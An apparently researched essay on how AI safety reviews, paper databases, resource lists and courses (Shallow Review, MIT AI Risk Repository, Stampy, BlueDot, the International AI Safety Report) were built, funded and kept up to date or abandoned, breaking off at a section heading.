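He wrote that nobody had read all the material, including the people who compiled it, and that the review probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims. He asked readers to shout at him about them. He had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for a grant but wrote the review without funding. He signed off with "See you in 5 years", but the next edition came out a year later. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* was written by technicalities (Leech's username), Stag and colleagues (2024), including Stephen McAleese and David Mathers.

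### How the team made the 2025 edition

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) was a much bigger project. Arb is the research consultancy where Leech works, and Coefficient Giving paid for the review. The review has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The team attributed the increase to searching harder and to growth in the field. Searching harder must account for most of the increase, because the team estimated that the field was growing by only about 20% a year.

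According to *Methodology*, on the review's website, the team collected every arXiv preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and every paper by about 120 researchers. They added every post on the Alignment Forum and every LessWrong post about AI. They also used conference pages, a year of Twitter, and link lists kept by others, including the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. So even a funded review depends partly on individuals who keep their own lists, and would get worse if several of them stopped.

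The team gathered about 300 links by hand, then wrote software to collect pages and used language models to extract details such as authors, discard irrelevant links and guess which agenda each paper belonged to. The models missed things systematically, so people rechecked and reclassified the filtered links. The team published about 3,300 candidate links with their code, although the same page describes the raw collection as "2000+" links, of which about 700 were included.

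The team also asked a language model to revise their categories to fit the papers, but weren't impressed by the result. They revised the previous year's categories themselves and divided about 70 agendas among the team. Ten friends read a draft of about 80 pages, and the team then asked 50 researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best.

The entry on unlearning shows the format. Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. Arb Research explained why this might help, classed the approach as suited to a fairly pessimistic view of how hard alignment is, and named 16 researchers. It also listed one critique and 18 results, and estimated 10 to 50 full-time staff. A newcomer could use the entry to find where to start reading in a few minutes, but the staff estimate is too wide for a funder to judge whether unlearning has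 too many people or too few.

The review is "shallow" because its makers weren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. That is about 140 hours for 70 entries, not counting the time spent collecting links, sorting them and editing. The first year of Shah's newsletter took him several times as long, but he read and explained many of the papers, while the review's team mostly skimmed and classified.

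Arb Research also used only public information and left out policy, misuse and much else. It admitted that it mostly captured work that people could already turn into a paper, and tended to miss early ideas. Its coverage of criticism was probably poor too. It therefore warned readers not to treat omission as strong evidence that a paper or researcher didn't matter.

The count of 800 links is also approximate. Listing a paper under several agendas is sensible, but some papers appear twice under the same one. The 57 items listed as attempts to make models misbehave include two copies of a paper on AI systems as insider threats, as well as a post about the research that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund.

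### Invented titles

Soon after the 2025 edition came out, a commenter from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, found errors in every reference in the entry on the company's work. The three results listed had correct links but invented titles, including the plausible-sounding "Self-Correction in Thought-Attractors: A Nudge Towards Alignment". The only critique listed was invented, and its link was a placeholder containing the words "example-critique". The commenter suspected a language model was responsible and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

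Arb Research replaced the three titles with real ones and deleted the critique. When another reader asked how much AI had helped write the post, the team said they had written it all themselves and pointed to their account of how they used language models. According to that account, they gave the models one simple task at a time, such as extracting details from papers or doing the final formatting, and closely watched the results.

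Both statements could be true of the prose. But the review is largely a list of references, as its authors say, and a model could have made these up while filling in or formatting a list that people had put together. The team doesn't seem to have explained how it happened. Whatever the cause, nobody checked this entry carefully enough, since anyone who clicked the link to the critique would have seen that it didn't work.

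Other errors lasted longer. In July 2026 the entry on synthetic data still credited a paper on inoculation prompting, a way of training models, to Said Boulite and colleagues, though the review elsewhere credits it to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. The synthetic data entry also gives Haotian Jiang as the first author of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which another entry credits to Jiaxin Wen. Wichers and Wen both appear in the synthetic data entry's list of researchers, so the team, or its software, had the right names but attached the wrong ones to the papers.

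Two bad entries out of about 70 don't show that much of the review is wrong, and the links in AE Studio's entry did lead to its real work. But a reader who copied a title or an author from the spreadsheet version would have passed the error on. Someone could check all 800 references by comparing each title and author list with the linked page. This would take a few days by hand and much less with software, so it's a little surprising that nobody seems to have published such a check.

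### Will there be a 2026 edition?

In the comments on the 2025 edition, one of the makers said they were considering updating the review in real time instead of once a year, and would discuss it "once we've recovered". They had also written that a list like this would eventually become too long to compile by hand, even with help from language models.

Neither a continuous version nor a 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The last edition covered the year to 30 November and came out in December, so the next one would only now be due, and its absence doesn't show that the series has ended.

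A continuously updated review would suit researchers who want to look something up mid-year, but it would need a permanent maintainer. An annual review needs a team for only part of the year, and the team can rest afterward. This is an advantage, since Larks and Shah both grew tired of their projects.

### What one author did and what a team did

| | Larks, 2021 edition | Shallow Review, 2025 edition |
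|---|---|---|
| Main reader | Donor | Researcher or newcomer |
| Sorted by | Organization | Line of research |
| Policy research | Included | Left out |
| Budgets and reserves | Given where available | Not collected |
| Opinions on individual papers | Often | Rarely, apart from links to critiques |

The money paid for broader coverage and some help with checking. One person could hardly have sorted thousands of links and asked 50 specialists for corrections. The team also published its data and code, which gave any successor a better starting point than six long essays. Readers who disliked the categories could use the spreadsheet to make their own.

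Larks's reviews were valuable to donors mostly because they depended on one person's judgment, which also made them hard to continue. A reviewer can find the main papers on an unfamiliar agenda in two hours, but can't decide in that time whether they were worth the money. The Shallow Review has also become less helpful for making that decision. Leech's 2023 edition often gave a project's funding in dollars, but by 2025 Arb Research no longer collected public funding figures.

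Coefficient Giving paid people to write the 2025 edition, which describes many projects it also funds. This is probably harmless in an index that doesn't rank anyone, but it would be a serious conflict of interest if Arb started to assess which projects deserved their grants. Almost any funder large enough to pay for the review would have the same conflict.

Only half of what Sempere suggested in 2022 has therefore happened. A large funder now pays for a yearly account of the field, but the account contains little from which the funder could learn that it was wrong. A small donor who wanted to know whether GovAI was still a good use of money would find no entry for it, because GovAI works on policy. For a technical group, the donor would find its papers, some names and perhaps a guess at the number of staff, and would have to judge alone whether the group was a good use of money.

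## Two databases: the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database and the MIT AI Risk Repository

Each edition of the Shallow Review covers about a year, so a reader who wants everything on a topic has to look through several. A database can hold all the years in one place if someone keeps adding to it. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, which lists research papers, in December 2020 and seem never to have released an update. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland has released four versions of the MIT AI Risk Repository since August 2024, but it lists risks rather than papers, so it doesn't replace the earlier database.

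### What Riedel and Deibel collected

The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database covered research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), which usually means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Like Larks, Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors judge organizations by their research. They also wanted to supply references for later projects such as a living review.

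The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database was meant to include every paper, book and report from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organizations that worked at least partly on TAI safety, among them MIRI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI. That came to about 360 items. The database also has about 570 others, collected less systematically, including older research, blog posts and work from other organizations. Everything is divided into technical research and "meta" research on subjects such as forecasting and governance.

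Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if it said something substantial about making TAI safe and was motivated by concern about TAI. They left out papers that researchers would probably have written without that concern, because otherwise they would have had to include every paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network. A paper didn't have to mention TAI, because some researchers avoid the subject for the sake of appearances. Quality hardly mattered, except that blog posts had to be fairly well known.

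They found papers by asking the organizations for lists, and nearly all replied. They also took references from review articles and bibliographies. Both methods are slow to pick up new work, because an organization may not yet know about its researchers' latest papers and a review can't cite papers that came out after it.

This made their most surprising result hard to interpret. Technical papers from the 17 organizations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Late reporting might explain some of the fall, but then meta research should have fallen too, and it didn't. Across all organizations, technical papers fell only from 92 to 82, so those from outside the 17 rose from 19 to 32. A donor who looked only at the 17, where the database's coverage was best, would have seen a decline, though some of the work may just have moved elsewhere. Riedel and Deibel didn't trust the figures enough to compare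 changes in individual organizations' output over time.

### Steinhardt's objection

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, objected that the lists of most-cited papers favored organizations such as DeepMind and CHAI. He pointed to two 2019 papers by Dan Hendrycks, who had also written for Shah's newsletter. The database included one with DeepMind co-authors on AugMix, a way of training image classifiers to cope with unfamiliar images. It didn't include the other, on how classifiers handle common problems such as blur and noise, which had no DeepMind co-authors but four times as many citations and would easily have topped the list for 2019.

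Steinhardt thought the bias probably hurt junior PhD students most. He said Hendrycks and another student, Aditi Raghunathan, would rank at or near the top in most years if the database included all their relevant work. He admitted he wasn't neutral, and he had written one of the papers in question with Raghunathan.

Riedel replied that the database favored safety organizations, and if anything small ones over large ones, because the small ones were more likely to answer emails. But Riedel agreed that there was no easy way to keep track of unaffiliated researchers and that this was unfair to them, and asked for any method that would find more papers per hour of work.

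They also disagreed about whether the missing papers belonged in the database. Riedel added the Hendrycks papers, along with work by Eric Wong and Jeremy Cohen on guaranteeing that small changes to an input can't fool a network. But Riedel expected to remove them at the next yearly review because the motivation for them seemed too near-term. Steinhardt pointed out that about half of the DeepMind papers would then have to go too, since they covered almost the same topics and some built on Wong's work. Riedel said most of those should go.

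Steinhardt suspected that the rule about motives made the bias worse, because someone who can't tell why a paper was written may judge it by the organization's name. He asked Riedel to imagine a small group at MIRI that worked on verification (proving that a network will behave as intended) and drew little interest from academics. He expected the database to include that group's papers. Wong's early paper had helped start a busy line of academic research on the same problem, and that success made the paper look like ordinary machine learning. Riedel answered that the imaginary MIRI papers shouldn't be included either, but conceded that they might have been, partly because MIRI would have spelled out the connection to TAI.

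Steinhardt seems to have been right about the bias. If the makers of a database start with a list of organizations, they will find an unaffiliated student's paper only when a review cites it or somebody mentions it. That matters less for comparing organizations, which was Riedel's priority. But a donor using the database to find promising students to support would have missed some of those who most needed the money.

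### Why sorting took longer than collecting

Collecting references was fairly easy. Riedel and Deibel kept them in Zotero, a program for managing references, and a plugin fetched citation counts from Google Scholar until Google blocked it for making too many requests. Judging over 1,500 papers was the hard part. Riedel and Deibel reported covering only about 930 items, but the Zotero library also held papers they had rejected, tagged "NotSafety", and borderline ones they had marked for another look.

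Steinhardt suggested including early papers that had opened up an important line of research, even if their connection to TAI was indirect. Riedel liked the idea, but neither Riedel nor Deibel had the technical expertise to apply it. Riedel couldn't tell from the abstracts, for example, that the papers by Wong and Raghunathan were especially notable. Overall citation counts wouldn't have settled the matter, because only citations from other TAI safety papers were relevant. Riedel and Deibel had tried asking experts and following citations, but both methods took too long for the number of new papers they found.

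Riedel worked on the database as a side project, outside a day job. Riedel and Deibel suggested that a graduate student in AI safety could maintain and expand it for a year, also as a side project, and would gain a broader view of the field. They didn't mention pay. Nobody seems to have taken the job, which isn't surprising, because a student who knew enough to recognize a notable paper would also have had their own papers to write.

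### The AI Safety Papers app

The database was awkward to browse as a spreadsheet, so Ozzie Gooen built a web app for it in 2021, called AI Safety Papers. It worked much like Google Scholar, but also displayed the Alignment Newsletter's summary of a paper if there was one. Shah told his readers they might prefer it to his own spreadsheet. Gooen used the app to get a quick idea of how promising a researcher or institution was.

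One researcher described their first visit to the app. The opening page was blank, with no obvious list of topics. A search for their own surname worked at once, but a search for their current topic found little of use. They thought the newsletter summaries were great, because commentary on a particular paper is hard to find through Google Scholar. Gooen agreed with much of this. He had made the app in a few weeks and expected to be busy with other projects, so he invited others to improve it.

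The app's newest data were from December 2020. Riedel and Deibel had expected to update the database every several months, but they don't seem to have released a later version. The last dated change to their announcement, in May 2021, added a license that let anyone reuse and change the data as long as they gave credit and shared the result on the same terms. A reader later asked Gooen to add papers from the past couple of years and offered to help find them, apparently without result.

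The license also left a practical problem. The public downloads dated from the day of release, and visitors couldn't export the Zotero library from its web page, so anyone who wanted a current copy had to ask Riedel or Deibel. A successor who couldn't reach either of them would have lacked any later corrections, including the papers Riedel added for Steinhardt.

### What the MIT AI Risk Repository contains

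The MIT AI Risk Repository collects other people's lists of AI risks. Each row describes one risk, such as a language model leaking sensitive information, in roughly the source's words. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) count 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They started the collection because people were using the same words for different problems. "Privacy", for example, could refer to a model revealing its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

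The team classifies the risks in two ways. One scheme records whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system is deployed. The other divides risks into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. The team built both schemes by revising existing ones until the risks fitted.

Alignment mostly falls under one of the 24 subdomains, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values." Readers can use the repository to see who has written about that risk and how they described it, but not to find research on preventing it.

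About 62% of the classified risks arise after an AI system goes into use and only 13% before. These percentages reflect what published risk lists cover. They don't measure how likely or serious the risks are, which Slattery and colleagues didn't try to estimate.

### How the team finds its documents

The original search was much more thorough than Riedel and Deibel's. It produced 17,288 records, and two reviewers used software that learned from their decisions and moved the most promising records to the top of the queue. They stopped after screening 7,945, when the software was no longer finding anything relevant. They had nearly missed a paper they already knew was important, because a fault in the software had placed it several thousand records down the queue. When they switched to a different model, the paper appeared among the first two records.

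Only 21 of the 74 documents came from searching databases. The team found another 13 by following citations, and the other 40 came from people's suggestions, nine during the original review and 31 later. The later suggestions came through a public form, from people who had written existing frameworks and from other experts. Authors who know about the project are therefore more likely to have their work included, which is a milder version of the bias that Steinhardt found. The team also left out non-English documents because it lacked the resources to find and translate them.

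The team screens the suggestions. It accepted 22 of the 44 it received up to March 2025 but only nine of the next 78. It publishes a record of everything it has included or excluded, according to *Repository Updates* (2024) by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider project that runs the repository.

### Who does the work

The 2026 paper has ten authors, but far fewer people handled each entry. Five extracted risks from the documents and three classified them. One reviewer classified each risk and discussed it with the others where necessary. Since the second version, one author has extracted and classified the risks for each update, taking unclear cases to the rest of the team.

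Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people do each job independently would reduce errors. They also haven't tested whether people outside the team would categorize the risks the same way. The classifications therefore depend on individual judgment almost as much as Riedel's did, although the judgments are easier to make. The coders record how the authors presented a risk and try not to interpret it further, whereas Riedel had to work out why someone had written a paper. The team also has written procedures and a standard spreadsheet, so a new coder could learn the job without sharing their predecessor's views.

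Coefficient Giving funded the work. By November 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page listed a core team of eight, including a software engineer, as well as outside collaborators and students. Three of the four people whom the paper credits with collecting the data were still on the core team, and the fourth, Emily Grundy, was listed as a former member.

On the same page, the initiative claims over 370,000 website users and 360 citations. These figures cover all of its projects, and it has an interest in making them look good, but a funder can use this sort of evidence. Riedel and Deibel, by contrast, had to ask readers to write in if their database had influenced a donation, so they could decide whether it was worth more effort.

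### Four versions, and none so far in 2026

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the history of the releases:

| Version | Date | Documents added | Risks added, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 200 |

The documents add up to the expected 74. The risks add up to about 1,870, and rounding can't easily explain the difference if the paper's total of 1,725 is right.

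In December 2024 the team said it planned to share an update every quarter in 2025, but it released only two new versions that year. The 2026 paper describes reviewing suggestions twice a year, which is closer to the team's actual pace. In August 2026, a guide to its resources that the MIT AI Risk Initiative wrote for AI assistants still listed version 4 as the latest. No fifth version seems to have appeared by early December, so the repository has apparently gone a year without adding any documents.

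The team worked on other projects in 2026. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presented a tool for exploring the repository together with the initiative's data on AI incidents and regulation. By November, Spencer Michaels was listed as a former member too. The initiative also has a newer database of 2,206 ways to reduce AI risks, taken from 47 documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* page, language models helped classify these, and the team checked the results against human reviewers. The same method could speed up updates to the risk repository.

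Parts of the website are out of date. In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative advertised over 1,700 risks from 65 documents on its home page, combining the new number of risks with the old number of documents. In November the *About Us* page still had both old numbers. The guide for AI assistants says to check the linked pages before giving exact counts, but that wouldn't have helped much here because these pages were outdated too.

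### Why only one of them kept going

The obvious explanation is money and staff. Riedel and Deibel had neither, and when they turned to other things, it was nobody's job to continue the TAI database. If the MIT team loses a member, it still has people who know how to prepare an update.

The MIT team also chose a job that stays manageable, because few people publish general lists of AI risks and an update means reading only about ten documents. Riedel and Deibel had to consider every paper that might be about TAI safety, and Silva's count suggests that researchers now publish many times more of those each year. Anyone who restarted their database under the old rules would have to judge the motives behind far more papers, and would probably need a salary or a lot of help from language models.

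As a result, the alignment field has a maintained database of risks but no maintained database of its papers from before the Shallow Review. The gap is worst for 2022, which fell between Larks's last review and the first Shallow Review.

Slattery and colleagues have promised to say on the website if they stop actively updating the repository and leave it as a static archive. This is a sensible promise that few maintainers make. But Shah promised three months' notice and then never quite decided to stop, and a team with several newer projects could also let updates lapse without deciding to end them. Gooen's simpler solution was to put the date of the latest data at the top of every results page, so visitors could see how old it was even if nobody was maintaining the site.

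## Reading lists, courses and question pages for newcomers

A database is most useful to someone who already has a topic in mind. Newcomers usually don't, so they need someone to tell them what to read first, which courses exist and who might fund them. Lists that do this go out of date as links break, programs close, and readings about older AI systems stop matching current ones. Readers notice a dead link immediately and find out about a closed program when they try to apply. It is harder to tell that an essay from 2020 is out of date, especially for a newcomer.

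### A list from October 2022

In October 2022 the forum user Akash published *Resources that (I think) new alignment researchers should know about*, a mix of readings, exercises, programs and advice about funding. Akash thought the AGI Safety Fundamentals course was a decent place to start, but warned that a popular curriculum might get people thinking in the same ways as everyone else.

The list went out of date quickly. It had eight entries for programs run by the AI safety community. By February 2023 Akash had marked one as closed and, in another, pointed readers to a different internship. Akash made no updates after that, though a note at the top warns readers.

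A commenter asked whether Akash would be happy for Stampy, a volunteer project that answers questions about AI safety, to take in the list's material and maintain it as a living document. Akash replied "Sure!"

The handover doesn't seem to have happened. Akash's list has no link to a Stampy version. Stampy's editors wrote their own pages on how to help with AI safety, but credited the ideas mostly to three other people. Some of Akash's material may have ended up there, but someone who finds the original list has no way of knowing. The agreement was two lines long, and neither person mentioned who would do the work or when.

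### What became of Stampy

Rob Miles, who also recorded Shah's newsletter as a podcast, started Stampy, whose website is AISafety.info. The site's answers range from basic arguments to summaries of technical research. Each answer is a Google document, so readers can suggest corrections without learning special software.

By 2023 the site had about 300 answers and hundreds more in draft. Volunteers wrote the software and helped with the answers. Five to ten paid "distillation fellows" worked remotely, turning research into plainer explanations. Steven Kaas led the fellows and Miles was in charge of quality. AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI* reported about $54,000 from the LTFF and $46,000 from another funder, all for the fellowships. That is roughly $330 for each published answer, though volunteers did part of the work and the money also paid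 for drafts. A third funder, Lightspeed Grants, had offered $75,000 for another fellowship but had not accepted a larger request to pay for developers.

The site had 15,000 visitors in one 30-day period that year, before the team had made much effort to promote it. Kaas cautioned against inferring much from this about the longer term.

Fellowships are a good way to get answers written, but someone has to reread them after the fellows leave. In *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal, the team at Stampy's AI Safety Info wrote that "Stampy is about to die." They had cut spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000, with a skeleton crew, and wanted $40,000 to cover three or four months. The page showed $395 in donations. With more money, they hoped to improve the chatbot, make videos, translate articles and write new ones. They didn't mention revising existing answers, which is probably harder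 to raise money for.

Stampy was still active in early 2026. A new answer on decision theory appeared in February. In March the front page, which Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* preserves, credited the site's upkeep to "a global team of specialists and volunteers" and invited readers to take a survey about its priorities. *Volunteer projects*, an undated list on the separate site AISafety.com, also describes Stampy as active and looking for people to suggest edits. It's unclear whether anyone was still being paid to work on it. If Akash's list had moved to Stampy, it would have been more likely to get corrections than on a forum, but its future would still have been uncertain.

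### AI Safety Support's links

Another commenter on Akash's list recommended a "giant list of useful links" that AI Safety Support kept, and said it stayed fairly up to date. AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people enter the field, offered coaching, a newsletter and a discussion group, and handled money for small projects.

It later closed too. In *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, JJ, who ran it, announced an indefinite pause and confirmed in the comments that burnout and lack of money were both reasons. The organization had run out of funds while waiting for the LTFF to decide on its application. JJ had also been talking to a donor who could have paid for a whole year, but the donor hesitated because they took the LTFF's delay as a sign that it had concerns about the organization.

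A few days after announcing the pause, JJ learned that the LTFF was itself short of money. JJ thought that knowing this earlier could have been critical, because it would have answered the donor's main worry, but by then it was too late. Even with full funding, JJ would not have wanted to still be in charge the next time the organization had to raise money.

One reader called the page of links a favorite resource for seeing what existed in AI safety. JJ said the discussion group could continue and that it would be good to find a new owner for it, but didn't say who, if anyone, would maintain the links. Passing a list to an organization protects it from one person losing interest, but doesn't help much if the organization also depends on one tired person and a pending grant.

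### AISafety.com and scheduled upkeep

Unlike the similarly named AISafety.info, AISafety.com collects lists of courses, communities, events, funders and other resources. The launch announcement, *AISafety.com resources for AI safety*, lists Søren Elverlin as owner and funder, Bryce Robertson as maintainer of the resources, and 18 volunteers. At first the team didn't accept donations and Elverlin paid the costs himself. In Alignment Ecosystem Development's *AISafety.com*, the nonprofit that supports the site now asks for money to maintain it.

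For a while the team made corrections whenever they heard about a change. This works well for news that people announce, but a program that quietly closes may never send anyone an email. In *Bryce Robertson's Quick takes*, Robertson (2025) announced on 8 January that they would also check every list on a schedule:

| List | Scheduled checks |
|---|---|
| Events and training | New entries twice a week; dates and deadlines every two weeks |
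| Funders | Whether applications are open every two weeks; whole list every three months |
| Map of organizations | Broken links every month; whole map every three months |
| Donation guide | Broken links every three months; whole guide every six months |
| Volunteer projects | Whole list every three months; ask owners for updates every six months |
| Communities | Whole list every three months; perhaps ask organizers every six months |
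| Courses; advisers | Whole list every three months |
| Jobs | Automatic updates from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization |

This adds up to about 200 checks a year, of which 130 are for events and training. The proportions seem sensible, since a reader who sees an old deadline may miss a program, while a course list that is two months old does little harm. Robertson described the schedule as a minimum and kept making immediate corrections. In 2025 he was still replying to announcements on LessWrong to say he had added a new funder, group or training program to the right list.

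The schedule covers broken links and closed programs but not the readings. At launch, AISafety.com saved work by taking its reading guide from AISafety.info, but this left that part of the site dependent on Stampy's editors.

One reader was about to suggest adding a "last updated" date to each page, then noticed by accident that there already was one. Robertson moved it to just below the title. Another reader asked for each funder's approval rate for the past year, because many people were afraid to leave their jobs without knowing their chances of getting funded. Robertson wondered whether low rates would put people off, but recorded the idea.

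Robertson doesn't seem to have reported whether the checks happened on time. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a similar list that Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026, links to AISafety.com's list of funders, which is some indirect evidence that the list is still useful. But a successor can learn from a schedule what to do and how often, which is more than Akash or JJ left behind.

### AGI Safety Fundamentals

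AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course that Akash recommended, began as a way to help a struggling reading group in Cambridge. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) In *How educational courses help build fields*, a co-founder of the training organization BlueDot Impact recalls that newcomers came to discuss technical papers, couldn't follow the conversation and left, and that the regulars had to keep explaining the same ideas. The usual advice to beginners in 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum or talk to a researcher.

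Dewi Erwan, later the other co-founder, worked on an introductory reading list with Richard Ngo, a PhD student at Cambridge who had written for Shah's newsletter. They tried it with a couple of groups. When the pandemic began, Erwan opened applications online, and 230 people applied for the second round.

At first Erwan ran the course and Ngo chose the readings. In *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), Ngo published an eight-week outline and promised to keep updating the full version until shortly before the next round. The previous round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators, who led the weekly discussions.

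One former participant wrote that they had always assumed a superintelligent AI must pursue goals, and that only the first version of the course had made them question this. They worried that all the required readings for that week were now based on that assumption. Ngo agreed, said it was hard to find a good enough reading, and swapped in part of a report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had examined the question more carefully.

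But Ngo's choices also reflected what Ngo thought was important. In the 2022 version, *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, Carlsmith's report was optional and a newer paper by Ngo was required. Each of the first four weeks, including the optional introduction to machine learning, had one required reading by Ngo. This may be because there were few good introductions to choose from. As a result, many newcomers learned the subject partly through one person's account, as readers of Shah's newsletter did. By BlueDot's own estimate, 123 people from the 2022 course were later working roughly full time on AI safety, and 20 of them wouldn't have been without it.

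The same version shows how readings go out of date. Ngo assigned a demonstration of Codex, a 2021 OpenAI system that writes code, and called it one of the most impressive deep learning models so far. That was reasonable in 2022, but a newcomer who started with that demonstration today would get a very outdated idea of what AI can do.

### BlueDot takes over the readings

Ngo, by then at OpenAI, was still designing the content for the round that began in February 2023, according to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment*. BlueDot then ran no alignment course for a year and rewrote the curriculum for March 2024. Adam Jones reviewed the results in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (2024).

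Jones had much more feedback than Shah or Larks did. Participants gave the required readings and videos 6,118 ratings, which averaged 4.35 out of 5. An article about the chipmaker Nvidia scored 3.7, so BlueDot removed it. An introduction to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, also scored 3.7, and BlueDot put out a call for better ones. BlueDot had also looked for substitutes for two other low-rated readings, on getting feedback and on trends in computing power, but found none that taught the same points better. It had already written its own introduction to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check, because it thought there was no good alternative.

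Jones also found that most optional readings had no more than about 20 readers each, and concluded that BlueDot should spend most of its effort on the required ones. Anyone maintaining a long list could save a lot of time by doing the same.

Ratings show the editors whether beginners found a reading clear and useful, but beginners can't be expected to know whether it's still correct or what the course has left out. BlueDot's *AI Alignment June 2024 retro* reports a more basic objection from a facilitator in the next round, who said the techniques in the course didn't help people address the fundamental problems underlying alignment.

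BlueDot changed the course again after three months. *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) reports that a team of five moved the most important machine-learning material into the first week and replaced some readings because the field had progressed. The team also added a session that included AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were misaligned. After that round, BlueDot considered dropping control because there were few good readings on it. It evidently changed its mind, since control is one of the main subjects of its current course.

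The clearest loss from the course was agent foundations, the theoretical work that Shah's newsletter had also often skipped. Ngo included it in 2021, and BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* had a unit on it. By October 2024, BlueDot Impact listed it among the topics the course didn't cover. Inverse reinforcement learning, a way of working out people's goals from their behavior, was also on that list, though it had been required reading in 2021.

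One reader was tempted to create a separate course to fill the gap, but thought BlueDot's decision was reasonable because slow theoretical work was less urgent if advanced AI was coming sooner, and most beginners wouldn't gain much from a week on it. This defense is fair, but people who learn about the field only from the required readings may not realize that anyone works on agent foundations, and a course can't easily list everything it omits.

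BlueDot made a bigger change after December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. It decided that its courses weren't comprehensive enough for the AI developments it expected. According to BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision*, staff interviewed more than 50 experts and planned new courses, with a specialist in charge of each subject. Jones had left for Anthropic by then.

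The current course, *Technical AI Safety*, takes 30 hours and is free. BlueDot has trained over 10,000 people across its courses and raised $71 million. It can afford to pay people to revise a reading list, and the course has continued since Ngo and Jones moved on.

The old versions are still online, and Ngo's 2021 outline, the 2022 document and the 2023 course page all have notices directing readers to something newer. These notices take almost no effort to write and prevent a good deal of confusion, but they don't reach people who find the course through another list. For example, the Centre for Effective Altruism's list of curricula for local groups, last updated on 4 October 2023, still recommends Ngo's curriculum.

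Some groups have made their own versions instead. In spring 2026 the student group MIT AI Alignment taught an eight-week course that it also called *AI Safety Fundamentals*. It covered machine learning and the path to more powerful AI, then the two ways an AI system could end up with the wrong goals, in much the same order Ngo used in 2021.

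## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report exists because governments asked for it, whereas most of the maintainers covered so far started work to fill a gap they saw. The report reviews research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. It is written for policymakers and covers what these systems can do, what harm they might cause and how to manage the risks. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which came out in February 2026 and is 220 pages long.

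### A commission from Bletchley Park

At the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, representatives of 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support a report on the state of the science. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Bengio won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and founded Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. His task was to summarize the best existing research without recommending policies.

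The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, inspired the report, as Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) notes. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and its full assessments take years. Bengio, by contrast, can overrule the governments' representatives, and he published an interim report about six months after the summit.

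Britain also provides the secretariat, the staff who organize the work. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the government had commissioned the first edition and given it operational support through its AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). For the 2026 edition, the secretariat had nine people from AISI and five from Mila. That is more people than the MIT AI Risk Repository has on its whole core team, though they may not all have worked full time. Nobody seems to have published the budget or the hours worked, so it's impossible to say what a new host would have to pay.

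### How the team made the 2026 edition

Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the writing of the first edition, advised Bengio during planning, from February to July 2025. They then stayed on as consultants so the new lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, could ask them for help, a kind of handover that Shah's newsletter and Larks's reviews never had.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that after a long consultation they limited the report's second edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered.

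The writing team of 34 included Bengio, the two lead writers and three chapter leads. They held quite different views. Sayash Kapoor, for example, expects people and organizations to adapt to AI fairly slowly, while Tom Davidson studies how AI might rapidly speed up its own development. Not all of the writers were senior, and according to the University of Cambridge, its PhD student Tiancheng Hu co-wrote the section on current capabilities. Students often read more of the new literature than their professors do, and Shah was also a student when he started his newsletter.

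Specialists from outside the team commented on early drafts. The writers then put the sections together and sent the whole draft to a larger group of reviewers:

- the Expert Advisory Panel, with one member each from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)
- senior advisers, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu
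- 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta
- about 30 civil society organizations, including GovAI, the policy group that Larks had reviewed for donors

The writers and Bengio considered the comments and used the ones they thought appropriate. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments along with the authors' responses. Bengio's team names its reviewers but doesn't seem to publish their comments, so readers can't tell which objections the team rejected.

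### What happens when the panel disagrees

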